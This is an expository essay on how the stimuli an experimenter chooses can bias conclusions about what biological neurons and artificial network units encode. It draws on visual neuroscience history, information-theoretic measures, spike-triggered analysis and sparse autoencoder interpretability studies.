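# How experimenter-chosen stimulus sets bias conclusions about what a network encodes

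## From recorded responses to claims about what a unit encodes

Much of what scientists believe about how brains and artificial neural networks work comes from one kind of experiment. The experimenter shows the system a set of inputs, records how strongly a single component responds to each, and looks for what the inputs that evoke strong responses have in common. The experimenter then labels the component accordingly, for example as an "edge detector" or a "face cell". The label is a claim about what the component encodes, meaning which property of the input its activity carries information about. This claim can be wrong even when the recording is flawless, because it depends on which inputs the experimenter chose.

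Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, give the example of a neuron in the visual cortex that responds strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They write that most visual neurons respond strongly to images with little or no meaning in common. It is hard to say what such a neuron encodes. If the experimenter had shown the truck among photographs of fruit and furniture, "trucks" would have looked like a good answer. All three objects have rows of repeated parts (legs, wheels, girders). The neuron may encode those rows, or the similarity may be a coincidence that a fourth picture would reveal. Wang and Ponce hypothesize that visual neurons encode features that are smaller than any object category and recur across many objects and scenes. People find these features hard to guess in advance, perhaps because people who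 look at a whole object lose the ability to pick out its local parts.

### The terms of the experiment

A *unit* is a biological neuron, an artificial neuron or a learned direction in a network's activations, treated as a function from inputs to a response. The *stimulus set* is the inputs on which the experimenter measures that response. For a biological neuron, the response is usually a firing rate, the number of electrical impulses ("spikes") per second.

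The standard illustration is a cell tuned to orientation, such as the one described in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser, 2014). The experimenter sweeps a bar at various angles across the cell's receptive field, the patch of the visual scene to which the cell responds. The response to each angle is the cell's spike rate during the sweep minus its rate while the screen was blank. This cell fires most for a bar at 45° and progressively less as the bar turns away from that angle. A plot of the average response against the angle is the cell's *tuning curve*, and 45° is its *preferred stimulus*. Its *selectivity* is how much more strongly it responds to some stimuli in the set than to others. The paper discusses a common selectivity index that compares the response at the preferred orientation with the response at right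 angles to it, on a scale that nominally runs from 0 to 1.

Preferred stimuli and selectivity indices are both easy to overinterpret. A preferred stimulus is only the best of those tested, so an experimenter who tests only bars will always find a preferred bar. Noise can inflate the selectivity index because the calculation treats whichever angle scored highest as preferred. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation tuning, added random noise to ten trials per direction, and obtained an index of 0.58 where the true value was 0. A well-tuned model cell came out at 0.83 against a true 0.77, which suggests that the problem mainly affects weakly tuned cells.

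The stimulus at the peak of a cell's tuning curve is also not always the one about which the cell is most informative. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, asked which stimuli evoke responses that leave the least uncertainty about the stimulus shown. In a model cell with little noise, these stimuli lay 37° to either side of the peak, close to the steepest parts of the tuning curve, where a small change in angle changes the firing rate most. With four times the noise, the stimulus at the peak became the best encoded. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* traces part of the confusion to the phrase "preferred stimulus", which encourages people to associate a neuron with whatever stimulus makes it fire most.

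This work often refers to three areas of the primate visual system. V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical stage of vision. Textbooks describe its cells as tuned to oriented contours, although Wang and Ponce note that they often respond more to particular natural photographs. V4 is an intermediate area whose neurons physiologists have modelled as tuned to elements of shape. Inferotemporal cortex, or IT, lies further along. Its neurons need complex features to activate them, and according to *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, researchers generally consider it the final stage of object recognition.

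An artificial neuron is much simpler than a cell. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds them up, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number. Researchers can read every weight exactly, but the weights aren't labelled with what they mean. So they run the physiologist's experiment. They feed the network text or images, record the neuron's output, and inspect the *top-activating examples*, the inputs that produced the highest values. Many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is the centipede problem again (the technical term is polysemanticity). The *sparse autoencoder* is meant to address this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes it as a small additional network with two halves. An encoder turns a vector x of the main network's activations into a longer vector a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), almost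 all of whose entries are zero on any given input. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x as W_dec a + b_dec. Each entry of a is a *feature*, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the main network. Researchers hope that a feature will track a single concept where a neuron tracks several. They still use neurons too, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description of its computation as autoencoder features do. With either kind of unit, researchers still need a stimulus set to get from recorded values to a name.

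### Three claims behind one word

"This unit encodes X" can mean that the unit responds to X within the set tested. It can mean that the unit responds to X and to little else. Or it can mean that the network uses the unit to represent X. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate these under the names sensitivity, specificity and functionality, and give sensitivity and specificity an exact form. Write s for the property of interest and r for the response. The entropy H measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits, and the mutual information I(s; r) measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Then:

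- sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the property that the response removes;
- specificity = I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the response's variability that the property explains.

Both measures depend heavily on which stimuli the experimenter shows. Suppose half the pictures are trucks and half are apples, and a unit fires for every truck and for no apple. Its sensitivity and specificity to "truck" are both 1, so it looks like a perfect truck detector. Now add centipedes and bridges, so that the four categories are equally common, and suppose the unit fires for these too. Only one in three of the pictures that make it fire is now a truck. Although the unit has not changed, the mutual information drops from 1 bit to about 0.12, and sensitivity and specificity both fall to about 0.15.

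Showing that a unit responds to X within a set takes the least evidence. It requires repeated trials and a difference between responses to X and to the alternatives that exceeds the noise. Even for this claim, the experimenter has to check for properties that vary together. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe. A response that depends only on colour will seem to carry information about ripeness. Using a variety that can also be green when ripe lets the two properties vary separately. Among the green apples alone, the response then carries no information about ripeness.

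The claim that a unit responds to little else is much harder to support, since it concerns everything the experimenter left out. Pohl and colleagues advise caution with such claims because they rest on null findings, such as no response to houses or tools. Recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, show how null findings can mislead. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes units that respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures presented. One of them fired 45% of its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge, one of twelve pictures in the set. This is not enough to call it a Stonehenge cell, because a unit that responds to 1% of all possible pictures will, on average, respond to one picture in a set of a hundred and still respond to a vast number that nobody showed it. *Sparse Representation in the Human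 Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006) reports a similar probabilistic analysis, which found the recordings consistent with neurons that each respond to a small fraction of stimuli. Showing that a unit responds to little else would require a broad set of stimuli, chosen in part to test whether it responds to other things.

Recordings alone cannot show whether the network uses the unit. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives the example of the retina, which carries information about the whole visual scene. A powerful enough decoder could therefore classify images from retinal activity, even though classifying images is not the retina's main purpose. Showing that the network uses the unit requires an intervention. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons in area MT of monkeys, where neurons respond to the direction of motion.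 Stimulating neurons with a given preferred direction pushed the monkeys' reports of what they saw towards that direction. This is good evidence that later stages of the brain use those neurons' activity as a signal of motion.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the same reasoning to a system that engineers understand completely, a simulated 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors running three video games. Some transistors had clean tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none of those shown was directly related to pixel brightness. Jonas and Kording also disabled the transistors one at a time. Some did simple general jobs such as addition, but disabling them stopped one game and not the others, so each could be mistaken for a "Donkey Kong transistor". An intervention is necessary for the claim about use,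 but it shows only that the unit matters for the behaviours the experimenter happened to test.

In language models, the words that activate a feature often differ from the words it makes the model produce. Arad and colleagues listed the 20 words or word-fragments that each sparse autoencoder feature most directly promotes in the output. A feature got a high input score if the words that activate it most are on its list, and a high output score if amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce words from the list. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two models in Google's Gemma 2 family, and few features scored high on both. One feature in an early layer fired reliably on the word "primary", but amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in a later layer promoted "hair" fluently, though its input score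 was zero. Steering the model's text worked two to three times as well when the researchers kept only features with high output scores, so choosing features by their top-activating examples alone often selects the wrong ones for steering.

Both scores depend on a list of words, and features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Some of these features may have functions that no word list could capture. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the example of features that help direct attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions in a text. Such a feature can have a precise function without matching any recognisable word at the input or output.

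### Where the experimenter's choices enter

Experimenters can choose a stimulus before they choose which unit to study. Mazurek and colleagues point out that physiologists working with microelectrodes often moved the electrode while showing an oriented stimulus and stopped at cells that responded selectively to it. A count of orientation-tuned cells made this way partly reflects how the cells were found. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, describe the extreme case of a researcher who studies human vision with far-infrared stimuli and learns, correctly, that visual neurons carry almost no information about these stimuli. The problem is harder to notice with ordinary stimulus sets, such as gratings or photographs of isolated objects, because they produce plenty of strong responses but don't show what a different set would have produced.

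Next the experimenter has to summarize each response. Wang and Ponce used the mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which is a reasonable convention. They also found that neurons in posterior IT responded more to textures at first and favoured object-based features later, so a narrower window could have led to a different description of the same neuron. Wibral and colleagues note that spike timing and spike rate may each carry no information about the stimulus alone but carry some together, so it is risky to discard even a part of the response that looks uninformative. With artificial units the usual summary is the list of top-activating examples, which leaves out every moderate response. A unit that responds weakly to thousands of inputs and strongly to a handful will therefore look like a detector for the handful.

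Finally, the set of descriptions a method can propose is its *hypothesis space*. Wibral and colleagues give the example of pictures of fruit, which an experimenter may sort by color, into red and green, or by kind, into apples and pears. The same recordings will yield different amounts of mutual information under the two schemes, and comparing the amounts shows which scheme fits the neuron better, but only among the schemes someone thought to try. Pohl and colleagues describe a unit that fires when exactly one of two independent properties is present, where each property is present half the time. The unit's response carries no information about either property alone, so an experimenter who tests them one by one will find nothing, even though the two together determine the response exactly. In automated interpretability, where a language model writes the descriptions, the hypothesis space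 consists of the descriptions that model can write after seeing the examples. If Wang and Ponce are right that visual neurons encode features smaller than objects, a list of object names contains no correct description of the neuron that responds to the centipede, the truck and the bridge, however many photographs the experimenter adds.

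## How the choice of stimuli changes the measured tuning

A tuning curve averages over every property of the stimulus except the one it plots. Write x for a whole stimulus, such as a photograph, f(x) for the unit's mean response to it over repeated trials, and s(x) for the property on the horizontal axis. The tuning curve is then

t(s) = E[f(x) | s(x) = s].

The measured tuning t at the value s is the unit's average response to all the stimuli in the set whose property has that value. The function f depends only on the unit, but t also depends on how often each stimulus occurs in the set, which the experimenter chooses, so t can change while f stays the same.

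Suppose a unit fires at 10 spikes per second for any picture with a row of repeated parts and stays silent for all others. An experimenter who hasn't thought of repeated parts compares pictures with and without vehicles. If 8 in 10 of the vehicle pictures are side views showing a row of wheels, the average response to vehicles is 8 spikes per second. If most are front views and only 2 in 10 show a row, the average is 2. Two laboratories could both record accurately from this unit and publish these different averages. Their results are certain to agree only if the unit responds to nothing but the property being tested, here the presence of a vehicle, or if both stimulus sets contain the same mix of other features at each value of that property.

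### Properties that vary together

In Pohl and colleagues' imagined example, ripe apples are red and unripe ones are green, so color and ripeness are completely confounded. In most stimulus sets, two properties are less strongly correlated, but the correlation still misleads. Suppose two properties, x1 and x2, are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation across the set is 0.9. The unit computes only x1, so f(x) = x1, where a negative value means firing below the baseline rate.

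Stimuli with x2 = 2 have x1 = 1.8 on average, so the unit's average response to them is 1.8. More generally, the measured curve against x2 is t(x2) = 0.9 × x2. This line is almost as steep as the curve against x1, which has a slope of 1, and it accounts for 81% of the variation in the unit's responses. The unit therefore looks tuned to x2, although changing x2 alone would not change its response. If an experimenter measured only x2, running more trials would not correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of the same misleading curve more precise.

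Using a set in which x1 and x2 vary independently avoids this problem. The average of x1 is then 0 at every value of x2, so the curve against x2 is flat. An experimenter who has only the correlated set can instead fit both properties at once by regression, but the fitted weights are less precise. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each weight is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 times what it would be in an uncorrelated set, so the same precision takes roughly five times as many trials.

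Correlations can hide tuning as well as create it. A unit that computes x1 − 0.9 × x2 has a flat curve against x2 in the original set, because the two contributions cancel. Reducing the correlation to zero is not quite enough to prevent misleading curves. If x1 equals x2² − 1 for every stimulus, the correlation is zero, but a unit that computes x1 will have a U-shaped curve against x2.

### A property that never changes

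Now suppose a unit fires at 20 spikes per second when a picture contains both features A and B, and is silent otherwise. A appears in half of the pictures. If every picture contains B, the unit fires for every picture with A and no others. Its sensitivity and specificity for A are both 1, and the experimenter cannot discover that B matters by reanalyzing the recordings, because every trial includes B. If no picture contains B, the unit never fires, and the experimenter will probably discard it as unresponsive.

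When B appears in half of the pictures, independently of A, the average response to A is 10 spikes per second and the mutual information between A and the response is 0.31 bits, compared with 1 bit when B is in every picture. Regression can't reveal the effect of B if every picture contains it, because regression can only assign a weight to something that varies.

Failing to vary a property can even reverse the conclusion about what a neuron detects. Wibral and colleagues describe a neuron that follows the exactly-one-of-two rule from Pohl and colleagues' example, firing for a bar at either of two positions but not at both. If the experimenter always leaves the second position empty, the neuron will seem to detect a bar at the first, but if the second position always has a bar, the neuron will fire only when the first is empty.

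### A straight line through part of a curve

Experimenters often summarize a unit's tuning with a fitted line, which depends on where the stimuli lie. Suppose a unit computes f(x) = x², where the stimulus x is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Writing x = m + σz, where z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gives a covariance of 2mσ². The variance is σ², so the slope is 2m and doesn't depend on σ.

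A laboratory that centres its stimuli on +1 therefore measures a slope of +2 and reports that the unit prefers high values. A second laboratory, with stimuli centred on −1, measures a slope of −2 and reports that the unit prefers low values. A third, with stimuli centred on 0, measures a slope of 0 and reports no tuning. The problem is hard to detect from the quality of the fit in the off-centre sets, because with σ = 0.5 the line accounts for 89% of the variance in each. But the line from the set centred on +1 predicts a response of −2.75 at x = −1, where the unit's actual response is 1.

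In this example, the tuning curve, t(x) = x², stayed the same because the unit depends only on x. The stimulus set determined only which part of the curve the experimenter saw. Similarly, a set that covers one flank of a bell-shaped tuning curve will make the tuning look ramp-shaped. When the property is known, the experimenter can easily correct this by extending the stimulus range and plotting average responses in narrow bins before fitting anything.

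### Stimuli that nobody showed

A simple calculation shows how strongly a run of silent trials supports the claim that a unit, such as the Stonehenge one, responds to little else. If a fraction p of all possible stimuli would drive the unit, the chance that n random stimuli all fail to drive it is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this outcome solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and is close to 3/n for n above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report that they have never had a particular serious complication. The rule comes from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Even at n = 20, it gives 15%, close to the exact value of 14%.

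If a unit did not respond to any of 100 random stimuli, the 95% upper bound on the fraction of stimuli that drive it is 3%. If there are 10,000 things the unit could respond to, as many as 300 of them might still drive it. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the experimenter would need to show 30,000 random stimuli and get no response to any of them. The stimuli also have to be independent draws from the population the claim is about. Photographs of 100 different celebrities support a bound for celebrities, but ten photographs each of ten celebrities support a much weaker one, because photographs of the same person are not independent draws.

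### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported the best-known test of this reasoning in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from the medial temporal lobes of eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One unit, in the hippocampus, fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It produced about five spikes per photograph between 300 and 600 milliseconds after onset, compared with an average of 0.02 spikes in the 700 milliseconds before a picture appeared. It responded very weakly or not at all to the rest of the 87 pictures the patient saw.

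Quian Quiroga and colleagues guarded well against confounding by choosing pictures of each person that differed as much as possible in clothing, size and viewpoint. A shared colour or outline is therefore an unlikely explanation for the responses. A unit in another patient responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, to pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and to her written name, which has no visual feature in common with her face. This is strong evidence that these units respond to a person across very different images.

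Units that responded to only one person in the experiment may still respond to others. If the 80 or so pictures that failed to drive the Aniston unit were random draws, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of just under 4% on the share of all pictures that would drive it. That bound is too low, because the pictures were neither random nor independent. Each patient first saw an average of 94 pictures in a screening session, some of them chosen after an interview about the patient's interests and acquaintances. A later session concentrated on the people or things that had driven any of the recorded units, with three to eight versions of each. It typically had about 89 pictures, with multiple views of about 14 people or things and single views of some others. If the 80 pictures showed 30 different people or things, the bound is closer to 10%.

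The unit also did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. A session with only pictures of the couple would have missed its response to her. This is the omission problem in reverse, because the unit responded to Aniston only when Pitt was absent.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that each such neuron codes for a single thing. Of the 51 units that responded consistently to different views of something, eight did so for two different people or objects. The researchers also argued that finding many responsive neurons in half an hour suggests that each has more than one preferred item. If a neuron preferred exactly one item among 10,000, a set of 94 random pictures would have only about a 1% chance of including it.

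Waydo and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate. Let a be the fraction of stimuli that a neuron responds to. Before seeing any data, they treated every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the neuron then responds to k of S stimuli, by Bayes' rule the probability of each value is proportional to a^k × (1 − a)^(S − k). For a neuron that responds to none of 100 stimuli, this gives a 95% upper bound on a of 2.9%, almost the same as the 3% given by the rule of three. For a neuron that responds to one of the 100, the bound rises to 4.6%.

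Data from a single neuron are consistent with a wide range of values of a, so Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to whole sessions, each with about 42 units and 88 pictures, and averaged over 34 sessions and 1,425 units. The mean estimate of a was 0.54%, with a 95% probability that a is below 1.4%. Based on earlier work on object recognition, they assumed that an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 objects. At 0.54%, a neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

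The figure of 50 to 150 is an average over all the recorded units, most of which responded to nothing, but it is sometimes read as a measurement of the Aniston cell. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, write that 50 to 150 other images would drive "this neuron". The estimate also depends on the assumptions used. A unit counted as responding if its firing rose five standard deviations above baseline. With a threshold of three, the mean estimate is 1.2%, or 120 to 360 objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units, in case some of them have nothing to do with recognizing objects, raises the five-deviation estimate to 0.9%.

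Other considerations lower the estimate, so Waydo and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound. Electrodes miss the many neurons that stay silent throughout a session, and the pictures showed things that patients already knew, which probably evoke more responses than unfamiliar ones. They also allow that the neurons may signal how recent or familiar something is. Each neuron might then respond to one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things that the memory system is tracking at the time.

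The model predicts about 16 responsive units per session. The recordings had about 8, but these responded to about as many pictures as the model predicts. That would make sense if units differ widely in how many pictures they respond to. If they do, a unit reported because it responded to something is likely to have an above-average a. If these neurons do represent objects, it is reasonable to guess that the Aniston cell has dozens of untested triggers, but nobody has counted them.

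An experimenter can test a small artificial network on every pattern in its task. Gale and colleagues trained networks to sort patterns of 500 bits into ten classes, usually with 500 patterns in all. They called a hidden unit selective only if its responses to one class did not overlap with its responses to any pattern outside that class. Up to about 10% of the hidden units met this criterion. The test shows which units are selective among the patterns in the task, but there are 2^500 possible patterns of that length, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters must decide which of them it is reasonable to include.

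### Averaging the stimuli that make a unit fire

In all of these examples, the experimenter picks the property s before recording. *Spike-triggered averaging* avoids this choice. The experimenter shows a long random sequence, such as a flickering checkerboard, and averages the stimuli that came just before each spike. The average is bright in regions where bright squares tend to precede spikes, and grey where the stimulus makes no difference.

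Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, sets out when this average can be trusted. The analysis treats each stimulus as a vector x, which lists how far the intensity of each colour in each square departs from its mean at each moment. Even for a display of 256 squares, with three colours and a memory of 15 frames, x contains 11,520 numbers. The analysis assumes a *linear-nonlinear* unit, f(x) = N(w · x). The unit multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function N, which may include a threshold or a ceiling. The weights w form the unit's *filter*, which describes the stimulus pattern the unit is tuned to.

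The average recovers the direction of w if the stimulus distribution is *radially symmetric*, meaning that stimuli whose vectors have the same length are equally likely. Independent Gaussian noise at each square and moment has this property. This works because every stimulus x has a mirror image x* on the other side of w. The two vectors have the same length, so they are equally likely. They also have the same projection onto w, so the unit fires equally for both. Their components perpendicular to w cancel in the sum. Since the average consists of such pairs, it points along w.

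Chichilnisky tried this on macaque ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. For one cell, the average stimulus 45 milliseconds before a spike was a bright patch with a faint dark ring around it. The average faded to grey about 200 milliseconds before the spike, which is how far back the stimulus affects the cell's response. After estimating w, the experimenter can recover N by grouping moments with similar values of w · x and averaging the spike counts in each group.

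Without the symmetry, the spike-triggered average can point in the wrong direction even when the stimuli are uncorrelated. Suppose a unit responds only to the first of two pixels, so w = (1, 0), and fires when that pixel exceeds 1.5. The set contains four equally common stimuli: (2, 1), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−2, −1). The two pixels have equal variance and zero correlation. Only (2, 1) makes the unit fire, so the average is (2, 1), and the second pixel appears to have half the weight of the first. The set lacks the mirror image (2, −1), which would have cancelled this error. If the unit instead fired at a rate of 3 plus the value of the first pixel, the average would fall exactly along (1, 0), the correct direction. The error therefore comes from combining an asymmetric stimulus set with a nonlinear unit.

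Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, proved the general result that if the stimulus distribution is not radially symmetric, the average remains biased for some nonlinearity, even with unlimited data. With a radially symmetric distribution, the average recovers the direction of w only if the stimuli that trigger spikes have a nonzero average projection onto w. Complex cells, a type of neuron in V1, nearly violate this condition because they respond about equally to a pattern and to its negative. Their triggering stimuli average out to almost nothing, just as the unit that computes x² gave a slope of 0 in a set centred on 0. A related method, which compares the variance of the triggering stimuli with that of the whole set, can find such filters, but Paninski showed that in general it is reliable only for Gaussian stimuli.

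### Natural images and informative directions

The distribution of photographs is far from radially symmetric. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a smooth patch is much more common than a patch of random speckle with the same overall contrast. This blurs the spike-triggered average, because pixels that don't affect the unit vary together with pixels that do. For Gaussian stimuli, multiplying the average by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of pixels varies together, corrects the blur exactly. But photographs aren't Gaussian, and their pixels depend on one another in ways that pairwise covariances don't capture.

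Sharpee, Rust and Bialek measured the resulting error in simulations in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, first published in 2004. They simulated a V1 cell with a known filter and a threshold, and showed it 30-by-30-pixel patches of photographs. To rule out noise, they computed the average from the model's exact firing probabilities, which is equivalent to recording an unlimited number of responses. After the covariance correction, the overlap between the estimated filter and the true one was about 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The correction worked when they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same covariances.

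Their alternative, *maximally informative dimensions*, drops the requirement that the stimuli be Gaussian. Choose a candidate direction v and compute the projection y = v · x for every stimulus. Then compare two histograms, P_v(y) for all the stimuli and P_v(y | spike) for those that triggered a spike. The difference between them, in bits per spike, is

I(v) = ∫ P_v(y | spike) log2 [P_v(y | spike) / P_v(y)] dy.

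A computer searches for the v that maximizes I(v), the information that the projection v · x carries about the spikes. If the unit is linear-nonlinear, its firing depends on the stimulus x only through w · x, where w is the true filter, so no other projection can carry more information about the spikes, whatever the stimulus distribution or the nonlinearity N. With the same photographs and about 50,000 spikes, the overlap between the estimated v and w rose to 0.92.

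Sharpee and colleagues tested a model auditory neuron with two recordings, one of English prose and one of Russian. The spike-triggered averages differed between the languages, and neither matched the neuron's filter. The most informative directions estimated from the two recordings matched the filter and each other almost perfectly, so this method separated what the neuron computes from the statistics of the sounds.

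*Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli* compares the receptive fields of 42 neurons in guinea pig auditory cortex, each tested with guinea pig calls and with synthetic ripples of sound. The neurons' preferred frequencies, response delays and bandwidths often differed between the two. The paper argues that differences between the sounds cannot fully explain this. The receptive fields alone are weak evidence for that claim, because a fixed nonlinear unit also gives different linear fits for different stimulus sets. A change in the stimulus direction most informative about the neuron's response would be better evidence that the neuron has adapted to the stimuli.

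Even then, the experimenter has to search for enough directions at once. When a unit depends on two filters and the stimuli are correlated, a search for one direction can settle on one that the unit doesn't use at all. In a simulated complex cell with two filters, the best single direction captured about 60% of the information per spike, but in natural scenes a random direction often does as well. Two directions together captured about 90%, matching the true filters within error. To decide when to stop adding directions, Sharpee and colleagues compare the captured information with the total information per spike, which the experimenter can estimate without any model by repeating the same stimuli many times.

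The total is also measured on that stimulus set, so an analysis can match it and still miss features the unit depends on. If feature B has the same strength in every stimulus, its projection has the same histogram with and without a spike, and I(v) in that direction is zero however much the unit depends on B.

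## What hand-picked stimuli found and missed in visual neuroscience

Much of what physiologists know about visual neurons came from experimenters who picked stimuli by hand, listened to a cell's spikes over a loudspeaker and followed up whatever made it fire. This procedure is simpler than spike-triggered methods, which sift thousands of random or natural stimuli by computer. Some selection is unavoidable because, as Olshausen points out in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2^384 possible versions, more than 10^100.

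### The edge of a slide

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. Hubel recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981) that they planned to extend the work of Stephen Kuffler, who had shown that the retina's output cells respond well to a small spot of light. They projected bright spots through holes in metal slides, and for dark spots they used a piece of glass with a black dot glued to it. For about a month, the cortical cells did not respond to spots or rings.

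Hubel and Wiesel then found a cell that they managed to record from for nine hours. After three or four hours with only some vague, inconsistent responses, they were sliding the glass into its slot when the cell went off "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, sharp shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the black dot. The cell responded to this straight dark line only within a narrow range of orientations. According to Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*, reinserting the slide did not work at first, and Wiesel recalls that they then thought to change the orientation of its edge.

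The cells that Hubel and Wiesel later called simple have receptive fields made of parallel strips. Light excites the cell in some strips and inhibits it in others. Suppose a strip where darkness excites the cell is ten dots long, each dark dot in it adds 1 to the cell's input, and the cell fires only when the total exceeds 5. No single dot will make this cell fire, but a dark line along the strip will, because it adds 10. An experimenter who showed only single dots would conclude that the cell is not visual.

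Hubel and Wiesel spent months ruling out an optical artefact, like the rays that seem to come from a street light when one squints. The most convincing evidence was that several cells recorded in succession along one electrode path preferred different orientations. A flaw in the optics would probably have favoured the same orientation in all of them.

Lines then became a standard stimulus, but experimenters still had to choose their length. Hubel estimated that perhaps 10–20% of V1 cells respond best to a line of limited length, and some don't respond at all when the line is very long. He and Wiesel first noticed such cells in neighbouring areas and only later in V1. A laboratory that used only long bars would have discarded some of these cells as unresponsive.

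### A hand at the screen

Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972), in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, studied 263 neurons in and next to IT, usually with a slit of light that moved across a screen. When no light stimulus would drive one cell, they waved a hand at the screen and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts on it.

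When the experimenters ranked the stimuli by the cell's response, the order matched how much each shape looked to them like the shadow of a monkey's hand. It didn't match any simple physical dimension. The cell responded well to fingers pointing up or sideways, but very little to fingers pointing down. A preference for lines of one orientation can't explain this, because fingers pointing up and down are both vertical. "Hand" is therefore a reasonable name for what the cell preferred, but the ranking covers only shapes that the experimenters thought to try, and they judged the resemblance themselves. Some particular arrangement of prongs might have driven the cell just as well.

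Gross and colleagues called their usual stimuli "impoverished" and explained how they came to use others. They found more cells in IT proper than in the neighbouring cortex that responded to unusual shapes. But the neighbouring cells responded more readily to ordinary slits, so the experimenters had less reason to test them with other stimuli. The difference between the areas may partly reflect less thorough testing of the neighbouring cells.

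Their data on colour have a similar problem. They had not planned to test colour, and tried coloured slides only after the standard stimuli failed on one cell. Of the 52 cells they then tested with several colours, 19 had preferences that brightness could not explain. This proportion can't be used to estimate how common colour preferences are in IT, because most of the cells they studied in detail had barely responded to white light.

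### Reducing an object to its critical feature

A cell that responds to a hand might need the whole hand or only part of it. Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*, tested IT neurons with edges and bars as well as models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces, and tried to isolate the critical features whenever something worked. Keiji Tanaka and colleagues developed a systematic way of doing this, known as the *reduction method*:

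1. Show the cell many objects and choose the one that drives it most strongly.
2. Simplify the image of that object in one respect, for example by removing a part or replacing a texture with a plain colour.
3. If the cell responds as strongly as before, keep the simpler image. Otherwise, go back and try a different simplification.
4. Stop when every further simplification that you try weakens the response. What remains is the cell's *critical feature*.

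This is much better than naming a cell after the object it responds to most strongly. It could show, for instance, that a row of dark discs is enough to make a cell fire that also fires for a truck.

The result still depends on which object the experimenter starts with. Suppose the cell responds to any row of repeated parts. An experimenter who starts with a truck removes the cab and the cargo, turns the wheels into plain discs and reports "a row of discs". One who applies the same procedure to a centipede reports "a row of short parallel lines". Both reports correctly describe a stimulus sufficient to drive the cell, but neither gives the general rule.

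The order of the simplifications matters too. If the truck also has a row of rivets, and either the rivets or the wheels can drive the cell, whichever row the experimenter erases first will seem unnecessary and the other will then seem indispensable. Small losses can also add up. If the experimenter compares each image only with the previous one and dismisses 10% drops as noise, five steps can reduce the response to 59% of its original value.

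The procedure also never makes the image more complicated. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, group reduction with other methods that systematically alter an effective hand-picked stimulus. They note that neurons often respond even better to distorted versions than to the original. The simplest image that preserves a response can therefore be far from the cell's preferred stimulus, which is one reason they used the neuron's own responses to guide the search instead.

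### How much of V1 had physiologists explained?

By 2005, physiologists had studied V1 with bars, spots and gratings for more than four decades. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that as much as 85% of its function remained unexplained. They combined an estimate of the share of neurons that physiologists had adequately sampled with an estimate of how well models predict those neurons' responses to natural scenes. Olshausen summarizes the argument in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005).

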